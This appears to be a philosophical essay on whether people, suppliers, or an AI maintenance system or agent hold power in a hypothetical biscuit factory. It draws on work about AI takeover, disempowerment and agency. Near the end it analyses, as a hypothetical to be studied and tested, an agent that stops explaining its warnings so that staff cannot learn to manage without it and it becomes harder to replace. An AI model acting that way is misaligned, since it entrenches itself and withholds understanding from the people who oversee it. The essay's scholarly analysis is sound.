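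Lazar's reason is that those who effectively control a system have the power. A system that only applies programmed rules may be just a tool, and people are really subject to whoever put it in place. This fits the factory, where a planner who wants her oven repaired sooner talks to the manager, who can overrule a warning and send the fitters elsewhere.

But a manager's control can be nominal. If she follows 98 out of 100 of the AI system's warnings because she cannot tell a good one from a bad one, she is still formally in charge but cannot know when to use her authority.

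Lazar accepts that his answer has a limit, because a system may itself have power if its behaviour comes from its own learning and it works too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to control effectively. As a rough test, he proposes that A "very likely" has power over B if A can substantially affect B, could do otherwise, and is not under another agent's effective control. He thinks this requires much less than consciousness or moral agency, and considers chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude fairly clear cases of systems that exercise power over their users.

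Chatbots seem less clear cases. Lazar remarks that companies use them to govern users. When an image generator refuses to draw a celebrity, for example, it is following a rule that a company chose, so the company still controls at least that part of its behaviour. The test also needs a stricter sense of "could do otherwise". A thermostat would have done otherwise if the weather had been different, but nobody would call that an ability to choose.

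### The people who configure it

Parviz Shariff, an independent researcher, argues in *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) that a system without ambitions makes an organization more political. Shariff borrows Weber's point that the right to give an order does not guarantee that anyone will obey it. People in organizations behave in ways that create a gap between that right and actual obedience, whether or not they mean to. An AI agent has no interest of its own in gaining authority, so Shariff calls it "a perfect instrument" for whoever controls the design decisions that set its goal, what it may do, and which records it consults to find out whether it may act.

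In the biscuit factory, one number could be enough. Suppose the fitters don't have time to act on every warning, so the system ranks the machines by the hours the factory can expect to lose. A cracker mixer has a 60% chance of failing this week, and an oven for chocolate biscuits has a 40% chance. The factory would lose four hours if either failed.

Mixer: 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 hours

Oven: 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 hours

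The fitters are due to repair the mixer first. Then an analyst tells the system to count every hour lost on chocolate biscuits twice. This raises the oven's score to 3.2, so the fitters repair the oven before the mixer, this week and in every similar week.

The supervisor of the cracker line now has good reason to stay friendly with the analyst, who may have no formal authority over anybody. The analyst may not have wanted this influence. He may have typed a 2 because chocolate biscuits earn twice as much, without thinking about who would wait. Shariff observes that such decisions are often spread across engineering, purchasing and the supplier's settings, where companies do not record them as decisions about authority.

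However, the person who designed a system may not be able to change it later. If the analyst was a consultant who chose the number in March and left in April, his choice affects the cracker line all year, but the supervisor cannot bargain with him once he has left. She has to find whoever can change the number now. If the system learns, its designer may also be unable to foresee how it will pursue the goal he chose.

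Shariff argues for this answer but offers no evidence for it. He proposes an audit that would record who approves an agent's goal, who sets its limits and who controls its records, but he has not tested it. He also recommends that someone outside the technology department check these decisions, and acknowledges that this would limit a role he has a professional interest in holding.

### The system itself

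Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue in *The Digital Gorilla* that some advanced AI systems have become centres of power in their own right, and propose treating them as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. They do not claim that the systems are conscious or have intentions. Courts and governments came to treat companies as actors because it was practical, not because they thought a company had a soul, and Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI.

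Something counts as an actor on their test if others have to organize their behaviour around what it does, treat its outputs as decisions that need a response, and cannot easily bypass or override it. They say that when a fraud detection system flags an account and the bank freezes it, the bank is responding to another actor rather than using a tool. A market does not count, however much it affects people, because it is not a distinct entity that produces identifiable outputs.

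The factory's system could pass this test. The fitters and planners plan their work around its warnings, and they cannot ignore it if the insurer requires its clearance before a machine may start. This explains why the manager also has to adapt to the system she supposedly uses, which the other answers tend to miss.

But the museum's payroll program would pass this test too. Staff plan their Thursdays around its deadline, treat a missing payment as a decision, and can't get paid any other way. The test identifies things that people have to take into account, which may be exactly what a regulator needs, but it does not require discretion, which the head of facilities had and the payroll program lacked.

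The comparison with companies also has a weakness. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues mention that when the law began to recognize companies as actors, other people and institutions were already negotiating with them and holding them accountable. A company can change its conduct in response. They say people can contest an AI system as a distinct entity too, but a customer who contests a frozen account writes to the bank, and the bank decides whether to unfreeze it.

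### Nobody

If only agents can hold power, the system is not an agent, and no person controls it, then people depend on the system but nobody has the power. Lazar supports the first premise, claiming that "all power is ultimately exercised by agents". Timaite and Castelle (2025) support the second in *Agents Without Agency*, which examines how AI researchers use the word "agent" and finds little actual agency in current systems. Neither work concludes that nobody has power.

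In the biscuit factory example, the weakest claim is usually that no person controls the system. Somebody pays for it, somebody can change its settings, and somebody could keep the fitters in practice. Saying "nobody decided this" is also convenient for a manager or supplier. Timaite and Castelle warn that companies may use talk of autonomous agents to shift blame away from themselves. Companies could use talk of power that nobody holds in the same way.

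A convenient claim can still be true. Dowding's warning against assuming that powerful people cause every case of powerlessness also applies to software. Answering the question therefore requires a case in which people looked for someone in control and found nobody.

### Losing power that nobody else gains

People can also lose power without anyone gaining it. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales examines the fear that AI systems might seize power and leave humanity without it. He assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems will acquire a great deal of power, and asks whether humans would then have to lose theirs.

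Bales distinguishes power over others from power to do things, in reply to the argument that AI systems that gain power would take it from people because one side's gain is always another's loss. The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that money, technology and other resources help with almost any goal. These resources give power to do things, which one side can gain without the other losing any. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may become rich, while the patients she saves also become able to do more than before.

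Power over people does not always disempower them. Bales borrows the example of a basketball coach who decides how a team trains, with the players' consent and for their benefit. Only illegitimate power over people, which he calls domination, disempowers them by definition.

Bales distinguishes domination from two other ways of losing power. People are incapacitated if they can no longer get food and shelter, form relationships or otherwise build a good life. Humanity is disenfranchised if it loses its influence over how civilization develops. AI systems could cause either without trying to control anyone, for example by taking resources that people need.

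His argument requires AI systems to be very capable, deeply embedded in the economy and the military, and perhaps able to coordinate with one another. They must also be goal-driven, meaning that they choose actions because those actions promote some goal. The most extreme outcomes are more plausible if the goals are broad. A system that tries to make as much money as possible, forever, has more reason to control people than one that has a minute to advise on a single trade.

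AI systems probably also need abilities within a certain range to disempower people by controlling them. Weak systems could not control people, and extremely strong ones might have little use for human labour and face little threat from human resistance. Even systems between these extremes might do better by trading with people than by forcing them. Bales treats much of this as an open empirical question, and he guesses that AI systems will not seek power insatiably.

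A system that only predicts breakdowns meets hardly any of these requirements. In particular, it has no goal that controlling the planners would serve. Bales allows that domination can exist as an ability nobody uses, but he describes it as what AI systems could do to people if they wished. That description is hard to apply to a system that cannot wish for anything.

The fitters have still lost their skill at predicting faults. Bales mentions a similar possibility, that people might use AI in so many settings that the world becomes too complex for them to understand and shape, but sets it aside. He counts this as disempowerment, although no AI system has to seize power for it to happen. The factory's people can likewise lose "power to" without the system gaining "power over" them.

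### The same system under different control

Whether anybody gains power over the planners depends on how the factory runs the system. The table compares four arrangements.

| | Who can withhold its work | Who can redirect it | Whom people can bargain with | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A supplier runs it | The supplier | The supplier, and the factory within the settings it gets | The supplier | The supplier, through its price and terms |
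| The factory runs it | The managers | The managers, and the analyst who sets the weights | The managers and the analyst | The factory, and whichever line the weights favour |
| Nobody can alter it | Anyone who can switch all of it off | Nobody | Nobody | Whichever line its old settings favour |
| It pursues a goal as an agent | The agent, within limits, and managers who can stop it | Managers set the goal and the agent chooses the steps | The managers, and perhaps the agent | The factory, and perhaps the agent |

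When a supplier runs the system, the supplier's power depends largely on the factory's alternatives. Suppose an hour of machine time is worth £200. If the fitters never learned to predict faults, the factory would lose 80 more hours a month without the system, so the system would be worth up to £16,000 a month. If the fitters still had their old skill, the factory would lose 32 more hours, and the system would be worth up to £6,400. If a second supplier could take over with all the old records, the factory would lose only 3 more hours by switching, so the first supplier could charge at most £600 more than its rival.

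The supplier could gain this advantage without planning to. Its sales staff might raise the price a little every year until customers complained, without ever learning that the factory's last skilled fitter had retired. The supplier might also get its way on other matters, for example when it asks for a copy of the factory's production figures. Lazar adds that power is more worrying the more concentrated it is. A supplier with a small advantage over each of 300 factories may have little power over any one of them but a lot over the industry.

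If the factory runs the system itself, the supplier loses most of its power, but the planners depend on the forecasts as much as before. The power moves to people inside the factory, and the analyst's share depends on how much discretion he has. If the director fixes the weights and checks them every month, the cracker supervisor has no reason to be especially nice to the analyst and would do better to talk to the director.

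In both cases, the predictor copes with the uncertainty, but people have the power. They may not have sought it or even know they have it, but they can want things, and others can ask them to act differently.

### A system that nobody can alter

Suppose the factory has run its own system for twelve years. The programs that order parts, schedule the ovens and calculate bonuses all use its forecasts. The three people who understood it have retired. The last time somebody adjusted a warning level in the bakery, flour deliveries stopped for two days, and nobody has dared to change the system since. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues call this kind of dependence infrastructural embeddedness. As people redesign their work around a system, removing or changing it becomes very disruptive, and building its successor on top of it becomes easier than starting again.

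The system still double-counts hours lost on chocolate biscuits, although crackers now earn more. The chocolate line's supervisor benefits, but she cannot offer her priority to anybody or take it away. In Barry's sense she is lucky, like the textile curator with the warm office. The cracker supervisor keeps losing and has nobody to persuade, threaten or reward.

Arguably, this is power that nobody holds. Some philosophers, including Sally Haslanger, hold that social structures can have power over people. These structures are roughly the networks of roles, incentives and shared expectations that reliably produce certain outcomes for people in certain positions. If a manager had decided that crackers should always wait, people would call it power, and the cracker line waits just as long when the decision comes from a setting that nobody can change.

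Lazar accepts this use of the word as legitimate. But he reserves "power" for a relation between agents because no other concept describes that relation, whereas other concepts can describe how structures distribute benefits and burdens.

His choice works better in the factory. If the analyst could still change the weights, the cracker supervisor might do him favours on other matters, as curators might for a head of facilities who chose his own jobs. Once the system can't be changed, nobody can reward her for such favours, so using the word "power" would wrongly predict that she does them. She depends on a system that puts her line at a disadvantage, and she has lost the power to do anything about it.

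The "nobody" answer holds in this case, but real systems probably fit it less often than people claim. When people say that nobody can alter a system, they often mean that nobody wants to pay to alter it. If the factory could replace the system in eighteen months for £2 million, the board has power over whether to keep it, but not over which machine the fitters repair next week. An electrician who could cut off the electricity also has a crude kind of power, since he could threaten to stop the whole factory. But he could not use it to move the cracker mixer up the list, and people might doubt that he would risk his job.

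### An agent that can make a deal

Suppose instead that the managers give an AI agent the goal of keeping lost machine time below 50 hours a month without exceeding the repair budget. The agent reads the sensors, books the fitters, orders parts and exchanges messages with the planners. One Tuesday a planner asks it to leave an oven alone until Sunday so that she can finish an order.

The delay would raise the oven's chance of failing from 10% to 25%. Each failure takes four hours, so the factory would lose an expected 0.6 hours. The agent replies that it will wait if she leaves three other machines idle on Sunday. Fitters could then service them without interrupting production, which would save three planned one-hour stops. She agrees, and the factory can expect to gain 2.4 hours overall.

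This looks a lot like bargaining. The planner got what she wanted because of what she offered, and no manager had settled the matter beforehand. The agent therefore seems to have the discretion that the payroll program lacked. It may only have followed a longer formula, but nobody had worked out what it would do about Sunday, whereas whoever wrote the payroll program could have said in advance what would happen to a late timesheet.

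The managers still have power over the planner because they can change the agent's goal or switch it off. The agent may have some power too. But if it has no aims, the deal may be better described as an exercise of the managers' power, in a form they never thought of.

### Whether current agents have aims

In their working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026), Joyce Chai and Peter Railton treat agency as a matter of degree. They list seven capacities: representing one's surroundings, pursuing goals, expecting results, making decisions, planning, learning from feedback, and doing all this without outside control. A sponge larva that swims towards the light has a few of them, and so does a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room.

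According to Chai and Railton, current AI agents make plans, evaluate them, and form sub-goals on the way to an end goal. An agent told to buy a cinema ticket might check showtimes and reviews without further instructions. Humans still mostly set the end goals, and Chai and Railton see little reason to think that existing agents have conscious experiences. But they point out that a company can pursue its own goals without a unified mind.

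Symons and Abumusab (2024), in *Social Agency for Artifacts*, likewise reject a single threshold between agents and everything else. They think it is more useful to study which aspects of agency a system has, and to what degree.

Timaite and Castelle object to both approaches because both treat agency as a property of an individual system. Drawing on sociology and anthropology, they argue that people attribute agency to one another, and that it cannot be separated from accountability. Someone is an agent when others praise or blame them, expect reasons from them, and recognize their rights and duties. Timaite and Castelle examined six definitions of an agent from 1990s AI research. All six included control over behaviour, but only one included any form of accountability.

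They suggest that people who use AI agents ask themselves a few questions. Would you blame the agent for a failure? Can it really answer for what it did, when its later explanations may have little to do with what produced its output? Would you give it a present and expect one in return? They think that if such questions sound absurd, the system has little agency in the sense that matters.

Timaite and Castelle's account explains why people argue with a colleague but only report a fault in a program. It seems to explain less well what it takes to act. A saboteur whom nobody suspects damages the machines on purpose, although nobody is holding him accountable. Timaite and Castelle could reply that people would blame him if they found out. But they would blame him because he had acted on purpose, which was already true before they found out.

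Chai and Railton's account has the opposite problem, because it counts very simple systems as agents. If a vacuum cleaner can have a little agency, then a little agency is not enough for power. The planner's deal with the factory agent required more, because the agent had to represent what she wanted, compare her offer with its goal, and change what it did as a result. It could do this whether or not anyone would ever give it a present.

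Bales reports a more basic objection from a reviewer of his paper, that perhaps nothing can have goals unless it "gives a damn", in the philosopher John Haugeland's phrase, and that this may require a body and a place in a social world. Bales gives this some weight but does not think it settles the matter, because a system might be goal-driven in some other way that is enough to cause concern. The planner might agree, since she has to free three machines on Sunday whether or not the agent cares.

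The stipulation that an AI system has no aims of its own and no awareness that others depend on it is therefore reasonable for the predictor but doubtful for the agent. Whether the agent's aims are its own is hardest to judge. The managers chose its end goal, but nobody gave it the goal of keeping three machines idle on Sunday. Human employees also get most of their work goals from someone else, but they have other goals too, such as going home on time. The agent may have nothing comparable.

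It is no easier to say whether the agent is aware that others depend on it. It could hardly have made the deal without representing in some way that the planner was waiting for its answer. But Chai and Railton report that researchers disagree about whether AI models really represent what other people think and want. Even a system that represented the planner as waiting might not be aware of it as a person would be. In 2026, AI developers also reported that some of their agents had acted outside their instructions, so an agent's sub-goals may not always be ones its managers would have chosen.

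### A strategy without awareness

Two kinds of strategy are found in Crozier. The weaker kind is inferred from behaviour, so an agent could have it without being aware of its position, if its behaviour used or preserved the uncertainty to its own advantage.

Suppose the agent adjusts how it writes its warnings according to how many hours the factory loses. When it gives reasons, the fitters sometimes disagree and put off the repair, and the factory loses 52 hours a month. When it names only the machine and the time, they do as it says, and the factory loses 47. This feedback gradually leads the agent to stop explaining. New fitters then learn nothing from it about why machines fail, and after a few years the factory would find it much harder to manage without the agent.

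The agent's behavior might remind an observer of the maintenance workers in the tobacco factories who hid the machine plans. The agent has kept other people from learning to deal with breakdowns, and it has become harder to replace. But this could have happened without the agent knowing that anyone depended on it, because the feedback favored a habit that happened to protect its position.

It is less clear that this is to the *agent's* advantage, because being hard to replace benefits the agent only if it has some interest in staying. The argument Bales examines suggests that it might, since a system that is still running and still has resources can usually do more for its goal, whatever that is. Chai and Railton similarly list plans to avoid interference among the risks of letting agents form their own sub-goals. But the short warnings could serve the interests of the factory, which loses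 five fewer hours a month, or of a supplier who wants to renew its contract, and either would explain them just as well.

To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need a situation in which the agent's assigned goal conflicts with protecting its position. For example, explaining old warnings to apprentices on quiet days might reduce the hours lost but also make the agent easier to replace. An agent that pursued only its assigned goal would explain the warnings once it had learned that doing so reduced the hours lost. If it stayed silent even after learning this, that would be better evidence of a strategy to protect its position, though still not of awareness.

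The researchers would also have to be careful not to tell the factory's agent that it wants to stay in use, because that would give it the motive they were looking for. Timaite and Castelle criticize experiments on deception in which researchers tell a model that it wants to achieve something and then treat what it does as evidence of its intentions.
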